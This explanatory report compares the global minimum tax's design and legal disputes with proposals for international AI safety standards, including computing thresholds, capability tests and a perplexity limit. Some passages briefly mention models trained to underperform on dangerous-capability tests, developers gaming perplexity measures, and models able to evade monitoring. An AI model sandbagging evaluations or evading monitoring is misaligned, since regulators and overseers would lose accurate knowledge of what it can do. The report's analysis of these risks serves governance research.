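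In June the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders at their summit in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the proposal, provided governments and civil society take part and compliance is compulsory. It points to two bodies that set standards for national authorities to enforce. The Financial Action Task Force writes rules against money laundering and blacklists countries that fall short, and the Basel Committee writes capital rules that national bank regulators apply. Both work without a treaty, as the common approach does.

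The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20, a wider group of large economies, in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026).

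The UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027, but its members cannot negotiate there. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as an informal forum for sharing evidence and good practice, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. They hope it will lead to an agreement with detailed annexes, but governments would have to give the Dialogue that task.

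One AI treaty exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, since many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. None of the 2026 initiatives has yet produced a text that a legislature could copy into law, like the model rules for tax.

### Model rules or a treaty for AI

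No published work settles whether a treaty or common rules without one would suit AI better. The tax case suggests the choice depends on whether a government can impose a requirement by itself or needs another government to give something up.

Most existing AI safety requirements do not need any other country to surrender a right. A country can require any developer that sells there to publish a safety framework, test its models and report serious incidents. Model rules suit these duties well because each country could legislate when it was ready, and an official commentary could change as testing methods improved. A treaty would add months or years of ratification and make every later correction harder.

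Other proposals resemble Pillar One. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government can pause a developer on its own territory, but it needs another government's consent to pause one abroad or to inspect a foreign data centre. Limits on what armies and intelligence agencies may build also depend on promises between states. Model rules for companies cannot secure that consent or those promises, so these measures would probably need a treaty.

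Such a treaty would be hard to conclude now. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. If the treaty needed ratification by the countries where most frontier developers are based, the United States would again have a veto, and China probably would too. Without that condition, the treaty could take effect sooner, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

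The best objection to model rules is that any country can stay out, and a single careless AI developer may do far more damage than a single tax haven. Countries can also refuse to ratify a treaty, but a treaty can make it harder for those that join to leave. That matters more in AI than in tax if one departure could be disastrous. This is a reason to seek a narrow treaty on inspections and pauses later, but not to delay ordinary safety duties until then.

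The main thing missing for AI is a political agreement among the countries that matter most. In October 2021, 137 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the tax statement before anyone had written the model rules. Only six governments signed the Paris Call. The existing forums are also poorly suited to the task. The G7 excludes China, and the UN's dialogue includes everyone but cannot negotiate. The Inclusive Framework shows that an organisation can open a negotiation to countries outside its membership, though Christians's criticism suggests that newcomers should help choose the agenda from the start.

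An AI version of the common approach could begin with the duties that American and European laws already share. Its most valuable part might be the promise to accept other countries' rules. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but it could agree not to retaliate when other countries apply theirs to American developers. The tax dispute shows that a later administration might break that promise, so the other countries would need to have their laws in force before then.

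## What the minimum measures, and whether AI safety can be measured

Countries can apply a common minimum only if they all measure the same thing in the same way. For tax, they agreed on a single figure, the effective tax rate, but AI safety has no equivalent. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure how capable models are, and Anthropic published its objections less than two weeks later.

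### From company accounts to top-up tax

Suppose a group pays €5 million in tax in country H. To find its effective tax rate there, the group starts with the profit that its companies in H reported for the consolidated accounts, which combine the whole group's results and which auditors normally check. It removes most dividends from other companies, because the company that paid them has already counted the profit. It then adds back bribes and large fines, which lower the profit in the accounts but should not lower the tax. Assume that the profit after these adjustments is €100 million.

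Next the group adds up the taxes on income that it pays in H. Value added tax and payroll taxes do not count. The rest is arithmetic:

- Effective tax rate = taxes ÷ profit = €5 million ÷ €100 million = 5%
- Gap = 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points
- Top-up tax = gap × profit = 10% × €100 million = €10 million

The final bill would be somewhat lower, since the rules also deduct an allowance for staff and equipment in H.

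Much of the difficulty comes from timing. Suppose a group in a country with a 20% tax buys a machine for €50 million. Its accounts spread the cost over five years, but the country's tax law lets it deduct everything at once. If the group earns €100 million in the first year before the cost of the machine, its accounts show a profit of €90 million. It pays 20% on only €50 million, which is €10 million, so its rate appears to be 11%. It would owe top-up tax even though it has only postponed some of its tax to later years. The rules therefore let the group count much of the postponed tax in the first year, at a rate of no more than 15%. That adds €6 million (15% of the €40 million difference) and raises the group's rate to almost 18%.

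### Why each country has its own rate

Using a group's average tax rate worldwide would be simpler, but it would hide the low rates in tax havens. Suppose the group in the example also earns €100 million in country J, where it pays €25 million. Across both countries it pays €30 million on €200 million, which is 15%. If the minimum applied to that average, the group would owe nothing more, and H could go on attracting profit with its 5% rate.

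The average would even reward profit shifting. If the group had started with all €200 million in J, it would have paid €50 million in tax. Under a worldwide minimum, moving half the profit to H would save it €20 million, as much as with no minimum. When the group's rate is calculated separately for each country, it owes €10 million of top-up tax in H and saves only €10 million.

Calculating a separate rate for each country also makes it possible to divide the money. If the rate in H falls below the minimum, H can collect a definite amount through a domestic top-up tax, and other countries know how much remains to be collected if H does nothing. With a single worldwide rate, a shortfall couldn't be assigned to any particular country.

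Some averaging remains inside each country. If a group has two equally profitable subsidiaries in H, and one pays no tax while the other pays 30%, the group still meets the minimum. This matters less, because Pillar Two is meant to stop countries undercutting each other, and H still taxes the group at 15% overall.

### What it took to define one figure

The minimum tax works largely because it relies on accounts that companies already produced. Accounting standards define profit, companies employ people to calculate it, and auditors check the result, so the negotiators had to agree only on the adjustments. The effective tax rate is also closely tied to the revenue governments want, since a group whose rate rises from 5% to 15% has usually paid more tax.

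A country can manipulate this figure. Country H could raise its tax to 15%, collect €15 million and give €10 million back to the group as a subsidy. If the subsidy counted as extra profit, the measured rate would be about 14%, although the group would be only €5 million worse off. The OECD's January 2026 package refers to continuing work on such "related benefits".

Even with ready-made accounts, working out the details took years. The OECD lists seven rounds of guidance between February 2023 and September 2026, on top of the original commentary. They cover topics such as currency conversion, tax credits and what happens when a group postpones a tax for too long. The guidance of May 2026 deals with companies whose financial year lasts 52 or 53 weeks. In September the Inclusive Framework decided that "explicitly conditional taxes" would not count towards the rate.

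In January 2026 members also agreed on a simpler calculation, because businesses had complained about the burden. A group can take its profit and taxes, with few adjustments, from the figures its subsidiaries already send to the parent company for the accounts. If the resulting rate is at least 15%, the group owes no top-up tax in that country. This permanent safe harbour will be available in every country from the start of 2027, and in some cases it already applies to 2026. An older, temporary test will run for an extra year to cover the transition.

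In country H, the simpler calculation would give a rate of about 5%, so the group would still have to do the full calculation. In a country with a 25% tax and few tax breaks, the full calculation would almost always show that no top-up tax is due, so skipping it saves work without losing revenue. According to the OECD, members will also explore building the simpler method into the main rules, partly to help countries with few tax officials.

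Governments took more than four years after the political agreement to settle on a permanent simple test for the minimum tax, even though the test uses figures that companies already had. AI safety would be harder to measure. Governments want to reduce the risk of a disaster, but they have no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate how likely one is. They would have to measure something else and hope that it rises and falls with the risk.

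### Computing power and company size

Most laws on frontier AI begin with the amount of computing used to train a model, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model poses large-scale risks, but below California's threshold of 10^26.

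These thresholds decide only which developers have duties, just as Pillar Two's €750 million revenue threshold decides which companies are covered. Unlike the 15% minimum rate, they don't set a standard to meet. A model may be perfectly safe and still exceed a threshold, and falling below one doesn't mean a developer has met any safety standard.

Computing thresholds also go out of date quickly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when California was drafting its law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects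 the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice more credible.

The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. backslashN thinks dangerous models may soon need much less than a large computing cluster, which would be bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring such clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Even so, a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's models is a poor guide to which models matter.

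A fixed computing threshold can quickly become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a government would have to lower its threshold by a factor of about ten to keep covering the same abilities.

A developer can also stay under the threshold on purpose by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by having the model do more of its computing when it answers questions instead of during training. Regulators would find this hard to detect, because developers usually keep their training figures secret from competitors.

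Company size is easier to check. Like Pillar Two, California's $500 million revenue threshold relies on audited accounts, and a developer can hardly hide that much in sales. But revenue is an even weaker indicator of risk than computing power. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing falls below the threshold, however powerful its model. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that only large ones can build now, and a revenue threshold will miss more of them. In California and New York, a developer under either threshold avoids most of the duties.

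### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests come closer to measuring danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers specify in advance, in their safety frameworks, which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and use such tests to check whether a model has them.

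Such results are less exact than a tax rate. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. A larger trial would show whether the difference is real, but it would take more time and money, and developers would have to repeat it for each new model.

Even an exact test result would show only what a model can do in the wrong hands, while safety also depends on who has access and how well the safeguards work. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify. Companies like high scores when they advertise a model, but if a legal limit attached costly duties to a high score, they would have reason to test carelessly or to train the model to do badly on the test.

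Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and developers have stopped reporting their scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A test of dangerous abilities can also become too easy, and then it no longer distinguishes a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

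In early 2025 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that many governance plans gave them. Models have become far more capable since then, which makes good tests both more important and harder to design. Developers can use capability tests to decide when to take more care, but the tests cannot yet produce a number that every country could write into law, as governments did with the 15% minimum tax rate, and leave unchanged for ten years.

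### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Developers first train a model to predict text, in a stage known as pretraining, and only later teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. Evaluators take a text that it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

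perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

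On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer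 that broke the rules.

Perplexity shares some of the strengths of the effective tax rate. It is one number, and developers already calculate it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a computing threshold misses. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to computing power for this reason.

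OpenAI's own figures show why that could matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

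Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A Chinese account of the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

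Kaplan also warned that developers could easily worsen their measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, although the model may be as capable as any other. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones would require them to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model to find out what it can really do.

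Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

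Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Tax would have roughly the same problem if every company defined profit its own way. The lack of comparability is the easiest problem to fix, since Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could readily build a shared test set.

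Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, though they think other ways of slowing AI development would work better. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and hope that a first standard would make later improvements easier. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods and save them up. Those methods could make AI advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or a company broke it. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, in which case a limit on pretraining would come too late.

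Reinforcement learning is the most serious problem for the proposal, because developers get much of their progress from it and both companies agree that perplexity does not capture it. Perplexity could still be one measure among several, but a limit on it would cap capability without setting a minimum level of safety.

### Why a measure stops working when it becomes a rule

All these measures are proxies for a risk that nobody can observe directly. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Perplexity may track capability well while developers are only trying to build good models, but once a limit depends on it, they have a reason to build models whose perplexity no longer reflects their capability.

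This problem is much smaller for tax. A group can use loopholes to raise its measured rate, but the most direct way to reach 15% is to pay more tax, which is the purpose of the rule. An AI developer can satisfy a computing or perplexity limit without making its model any safer.

A good proxy would also have to apply to each model separately, for the same reason that Pillar Two applies to each country separately. Otherwise a developer with nine safe models and one dangerous one could meet the standard on average.

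### A minimum for process

Governments can regulate AI without a measure of safety by requiring developers to follow a process. A law can make developers test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, publish the results before release and report serious incidents afterwards. Officials can check whether a developer did these things without knowing how dangerous the model is. The American and European laws already rely mostly on such duties.

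Some process duties contain a number that works like the 15% tax rate. If countries agreed that developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, California's deadline would meet the minimum and New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter. Process duties also go out of date slowly. When a test of hacking ability becomes too easy, new guidance can include a harder one while the duty to test stays the same.

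Developers have begun to publish figures about their processes too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. A common minimum could build on this, for example by requiring human approval before AI agents take certain actions.

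A developer can carry out process duties badly, or carry them out well and ignore the results. Suppose two developers find and report that their models give novices substantial help with a biological attack. One delays its release to build better safeguards, and the other releases its model the next day. Both have met a duty to test and report. A useful minimum would therefore have to specify which dangers to test for, how much time and access testers get, and what a developer must do when a model fails.

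The case for a floor on process depends on two assumptions, that officials can verify what developers do even when they cannot measure the risk, and that careful testing and reporting make disasters less likely. The record of the tax and accounting systems supports the first. The second is plausible but has much less evidence behind it, because frontier safety duties are so new.

Process rules could eventually make better measurement possible. Large multinationals began reporting their profits and taxes country by country in 2016, years before the minimum tax, and the tax's temporary safe harbour uses those reports. If developers in many countries ran the same tests and reported incidents in the same format, governments could learn which test results tend to precede real harm, and might then be able to base a numerical limit on those results.

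## How other countries collect the tax a holdout does not

The group that pays 5% tax on its €100 million profit in country H still owes €10 million of top-up tax. H has the first claim to it, followed by the parent company's country, and then any other countries where the group has staff or property.

Parada explains in *Global Minimum Taxation* that some tax scholars call this a "fiscal fail-safe" because if one country does not tax a group up to the minimum, another will.

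### Three ways to collect €10 million

Suppose H introduces a domestic top-up tax. The group pays H €10 million on top of its original €5 million, and no other country collects anything. H can keep its ordinary 5% rate for smaller companies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (2022) specifies that other countries forgo the top-up tax only if H's tax follows the common calculation and H does not return the money through related benefits. The directive lets each member state choose whether to have a domestic top-up tax, but generally requires members to apply the other two rules.

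Suppose H does nothing, but the parent company is in country P, which has adopted the income inclusion rule. The parent pays the €10 million to P because it owns the subsidiary that earned the profit. The OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* says the charge depends on the parent's stake, so a parent that owned 80% of the subsidiary would pay €8 million. If P has not adopted the rule, the right to collect passes down the chain of ownership, and a holding company in country M that sits between the parent and the subsidiary would pay M instead.

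If H, P and every country in between do nothing, the undertaxed profits rule applies. Other countries that have adopted it and where the group operates divide the €10 million by a formula, which OECD Pillars' *Allocate Top-Up Tax to Relevant Jurisdictions* sets out:

share = 50% × (employees in the country ÷ employees in all adopting countries) + 50% × (tangible assets in the country ÷ tangible assets in all adopting countries)

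Suppose the group has 3,000 employees and €200 million of tangible assets (physical property such as buildings and machines) in country A, and 1,000 employees and €200 million of tangible assets in country B. A has three-quarters of the employees and half of the assets, so its share of the tax is 62.5% (half of 75% plus half of 50%), or €6.25 million. B gets the remaining 37.5%, or €3.75 million. Even if the group employs another 6,000 people in P, they do not count because P has not adopted the rule.

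A can collect its share as a separate tax or by refusing to let the group's local companies deduct some of their expenses. If A taxes profit at 25%, it has to refuse €25 million of deductions to raise €6.25 million. A company with only €15 million of expenses would pay €3.75 million extra that year, and A would have to carry the rest forward. OECD Pillars gives this as one reason for basing the formula on staff and property, since a country with plenty of both usually has enough expenses to disallow. Each country also has to decide which local company pays. The United Kingdom first works out the national share and then divides it among the group's British companies, according to the British tax authority's manual, *Multinational Top-up Tax and Domestic Top-up Tax*.

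| Countries that act | H collects | P collects | A collects | B collects | Group's total tax on its profit in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | €15m | 0 | 0 | 0 | €15m |
| P, but not H | €5m | €10m | 0 | 0 | €15m |
| A and B only | €5m | 0 | €6.25m | €3.75m | €15m |
| A only | €5m | 0 | €10m | 0 | €15m |
| None | €5m | 0 | 0 | 0 | €5m |

The group therefore pays the same amount as long as at least one of these countries collects the tax. If B repealed its law, A's share would rise from 62.5% to 100%, and B would lose its share of the revenue.

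### Profits in the parent's own country

The undertaxed profits rule can also reach profit that a group earns in its parent company's own country. Suppose P's normal tax rate is 21%, but research credits reduce the group's effective rate there to 9%, which is 6 percentage points below the 15% minimum. On a profit of €200 million, the shortfall is €12 million. The income inclusion rule would not collect it, because that rule mainly lets P tax subsidiaries abroad. If P has no domestic top-up tax, A can collect €7.5 million and B €4.5 million from the group's subsidiaries in their countries, even though those subsidiaries own no part of the parent and may never have paid it anything.

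An earlier version of the rule, called the undertaxed payments rule, would have raised much less from these profits. As Parada explains, it let a country refuse a deduction when a local company made a payment that escaped tax abroad. In 2020 the OECD proposed capping the tax collected at the missing tax rate multiplied by the deductible payments that group companies in the parent's country had received from group companies abroad. If those payments came to €50 million, A and B could have collected at most €3 million between them. The final rule no longer depends on any payment.

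This change helps explain why the rule alarmed the United States. Congress uses tax credits to encourage research at home, and the final rule allowed a foreign government to collect the tax that Congress had chosen not to collect. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Tax Measures Remain in Flux for Large Multinational Groups* (2026) identifies the rule as the part of Pillar Two that the Trump administration most opposed.

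In practice, American groups have not had to pay other countries top-up tax on their profits at home. In 2023 the Inclusive Framework agreed on a temporary safe harbour for profits in the parent's country if its headline tax rate was at least 20%, and the American federal rate is 21%. The side-by-side exemption replaced this safe harbour, starting with financial years that begin in 2026. The exemption does not cover the American subsidiaries of foreign groups, so other countries may still collect top-up tax on those subsidiaries' low-taxed profits in the United States.

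### What the backstop needs

A country can use the undertaxed profits rule only if the group has a company or branch there to charge. The formula ignores sales, so if a group has all its staff and property in countries without the rule, nobody collects the €10 million, even if the group sells a lot online to customers in A and B. This gap would be serious in a similar rule for AI developers, which can serve a country's users without opening an office there.

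The countries also have to agree on who collects first. If P, A and B each collected the full €10 million, the group would pay €35 million in tax on its €100 million profit in H, including the €5 million that H already charges. Members of the Inclusive Framework avoid this by accepting the same order and making the same calculation. Each country subtracts what those ahead of it have collected.

Sharing the tax takes more cooperation than collecting it from the parent. To check that €6.25 million is the right amount, A needs to know what the group earned in H, whether P has a claim, and how many people the group employs in B. The OECD gives this as one reason for using the undertaxed profits rule last. It relies on the standard return that groups file for the figures.

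Finally, enough countries have to adopt the rule that nearly every large group has staff or property in at least one of them. Matheson's *Pillar Two and the EU law challenges* lists ten countries outside the EU with the rule, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Adding all 27 EU members, a few of which have postponed the rule, would bring the total to only about a quarter of the Inclusive Framework. But a group with more than €750 million in revenue and no company in any of these countries must be unusual. A fairly small number of adopters can therefore cover most large multinationals, if they include major economies.

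### Tax treaties

Many countries have long taxed parent companies on some of the profits of their foreign subsidiaries. The income inclusion rule extends this practice. The undertaxed profits rule is more controversial because the company that pays the tax may have no claim to the profit.

Professors Sjoerd Douma and Georg Kofler set out the main objections in an opinion attached to AmCham Netherlands' *Pillar Two Consultation* (2023). A chamber of commerce that represents American companies commissioned the opinion, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but the professors also concede several points to the other side.

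The opinion concludes that the rule likely violates tax treaties between EU members and countries outside the EU. Most such treaties follow an OECD model that limits how much profit a country may attribute to a local company or branch. When a local company trades with its foreign affiliates, the country has to tax it roughly as if they were unrelated companies. Suppose the group's subsidiary in A earns €20 million on that basis. If A charges it another €6.25 million in tax because of profits in H, A is arguably taxing more than the treaty allows.

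Defenders of the rule can reply that A is taxing its own company. The OECD's model treaty has a "saving clause" under which a treaty generally does not restrict how a country taxes its own residents. Some see this as a general principle that applies even when a treaty does not state it.

Douma and Kofler reject this reply for several reasons. The charge may fall on the local branch of a foreign company, which is not a resident. They argue the clause was meant for rules such as those that tax a parent on its subsidiary's income. The charge may also combine missing tax from many countries, which can make it unclear which treaty applies to each part. Many countries, including the Netherlands, also declined to add the clause to their treaties.

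The defence looks reasonably strong when a treaty contains the clause and the company paying the charge is a resident. It is much weaker for branches. For treaties without the clause, it depends on courts accepting an unwritten principle. The result could therefore vary between pairs of countries. According to the opinion, if a treaty stopped A from collecting its share, B could still apply the rule and might collect more.

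Douma and Kofler recommend a multilateral treaty to remove the conflict and advise EU members not to apply the rule to profits outside the EU until one exists. But if EU members had followed this advice, countries that dislike the rule could have escaped it by not ratifying the treaty.

### Customary international law

Customary international law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. Douma and Kofler derive three principles from it. A state may tax its nationals, including companies formed under its law, on income from anywhere. It may do the same to foreigners who live or are established in its territory. It may tax other foreigners only on income that comes from its territory. None of these principles lets A tax the group's subsidiary in H, yet A collects tax because of what that subsidiary earned.

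One reply is that the 2021 agreement changed the custom, since well over a hundred governments endorsed Pillar Two. Douma and Kofler answer that the agreement was not legally binding and mentioned only a rule on undertaxed payments. They also note that the rule affects countries that chose not to adopt the minimum tax. Their point about the holdouts' consent is fair, although members of the Inclusive Framework did accept that others could apply the agreed rules.

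A group of law professors gave a different reply in a 2025 brief to the EU Court of Justice. According to RegFollower, a tax news service, they argued that states have long accepted taxes that reach across borders. Their examples include taxing parent companies on the income of foreign subsidiaries and refusing deductions when companies exploit differences between two countries' laws.

These examples show that countries do not treat foreign income as off limits, but the undertaxed profits rule is not exactly like them. A parent owns its subsidiary and benefits from its profit, whereas the subsidiary in A does not own the one in H. When a country refuses a deduction, a local company has normally made a payment, but the final version of the rule does not require one. The 2020 version was closer to these examples.

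Even if the rule breaches customary law, companies may be unable to stop it on that ground. According to the opinion for AmCham Netherlands, a court would likely set the EU directive aside only if the breach were obvious, which it probably is not. Customary law may therefore be more useful to governments that want to protest than to companies seeking a refund.

### The case at the EU Court of Justice

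The rule's most important legal test began in Belgium in July 2024, when the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (AmFree) asked the Constitutional Court to annul two articles of the country's minimum tax law. Four other business groups, from Arkansas, California, Kansas and Kentucky, joined the claim, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Business Challenge to Global Tax Sent to EU High Court* (2025).

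On 17 July 2025, Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice because it found that the contested articles came from the EU directive, whose validity it had no power to judge (*Entscheid Nr. 104/2025*, 2025). The EU court must decide whether the EU may make local companies pay for undertaxed profits elsewhere without considering what those companies can afford (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-519/25, American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce*, 2025). It must also consider rights to property and to conduct a business, equal treatment, free movement, legal certainty and the territorial limits of taxation.

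AmFree's property argument concerns companies that have little money of their own. The subsidiary in A might make a loss and still owe €6.25 million because it has many employees. The OECD defends the formula by arguing that companies with staff and assets are the most likely to be able to pay. That is probably true on average, but some large factories lose money. The group can afford the charge because it earned €100 million in H, but the subsidiary's creditors may have no right to that money.

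AmFree also complains that a company cannot know how much it owes until after the year ends. This is partly true of ordinary profit tax too, but a company can estimate that tax from its own accounts. The charge under the undertaxed profits rule also depends on figures from the whole group and on which other countries have acted.

The ten professors who defended the rule published their brief in *Will AmFree Kill the GLOBE?* (Magalhães, Christians and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Allison Christians, has criticised rich countries' control of the Pillar Two negotiations, so scholars can evidently object to how governments made the rules and still think them lawful. According to RegFollower, the professors call AmFree's objections essentially political and the rule a proportionate way to stop countries undercutting each other. They also argue that AmFree has suffered no harm, since neither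 the directive nor the national laws apply to companies outside the EU.

The harm argument is not decisive, because a charge on a Belgian subsidiary reduces the value of its American parent. AmFree probably has the harder case on the substance. Even the opinion for AmCham Netherlands concluded that the rule likely does not breach the EU's freedom of establishment, and that the Court would probably overturn a directive only for a manifest error. It is less clear how the Court will treat the arguments about property and ability to pay.

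The Court of Justice may also decide not to answer, because it does not rule on hypothetical questions. Wolters Kluwer's *The reference for a preliminary ruling on the compatibility of the UTPR* explains that the Belgian court accepted the claim because the rule could harm American companies. Most of those companies are now exempt. However, Matheson points out that the exemption starts only in 2026. American groups are therefore potentially exposed for 2025, mostly on low-taxed profits outside the United States, so the dispute is not yet purely hypothetical.

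The case still appears to be pending in December 2026. AmFree's lawyers expected a ruling by the end of 2026, according to Jones Day's *AmFree challenges legality of Pillar 2 in its European lawsuit* (2025). Matheson more recently expected only the hearing by then, so a judgment looks more likely in 2027.

### If the Court strikes the rule down

A defeat could end the rule throughout the EU, but the effect would depend on the Court's reasoning. If the rule breached the EU's charter of rights or its free movement rules, national courts would have to set aside the laws that implement it, according to Wolters Kluwer. If it breached only customary international law, each country's legal system would determine what happened to its own law. Belgium might then lose the rule while another member kept it.

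Other countries could keep applying the rule. If A were in the EU and B were the United Kingdom, B would collect the whole €10 million once A's law no longer applied. Only groups with no staff or property in any other adopting country would escape the tax. But ten or so countries would find it politically harder to keep the rule, since they would face disputes with foreign governments alone.

The domestic top-up tax and the income inclusion rule would survive such a judgment, since the Belgian question does not concern them, but a broader challenge could threaten them. Wolters Kluwer's *Why all top-up tax variants in the EU Pillar Two Directive collide* argues that all of the directive's top-up taxes conflict with the EU's fundamental freedoms. One remedy it proposes is to let groups average their tax rates across the EU, which would weaken the minimum, as a worldwide average would.

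Matheson sees a separate risk in the directive's legal basis. Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court, has questioned whether the EU may harmonise direct taxes unless doing so directly helps its internal market. She was discussing an earlier directive against tax avoidance, but the Pillar Two directive has the same legal basis. Matheson knew of no challenge on this ground. According to PwC's *EUDTG Newsalert* (2025), an earlier attempt to annul the Pillar Two directive failed because the applicant had no right to sue, so the Court did not consider whether the directive was lawful.

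These risks come partly from the EU's decision to use a directive. The directive made the rules compulsory for most members at once, but it also allows one judgment to affect all of them. Any amendment needs every member's consent, so the EU could not easily repair the rule if it lost in court.

### How often countries have used the rule

There seem to be no public figures for how often countries have charged tax under the undertaxed profits rule, but the number is probably close to zero so far. In the EU, the rule covers financial years that began on or after 31 December 2024, so for most groups the first year is 2025. Groups generally have 15 months after the end of a year to file the standard return, so most returns for 2025 are not due until the end of March 2027. When the Belgian court referred AmFree's case, PwC's *Belgian Constitutional Court refers case to CJEU on validity* said the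 Court of Justice might rule before the first filings under the rule were due.

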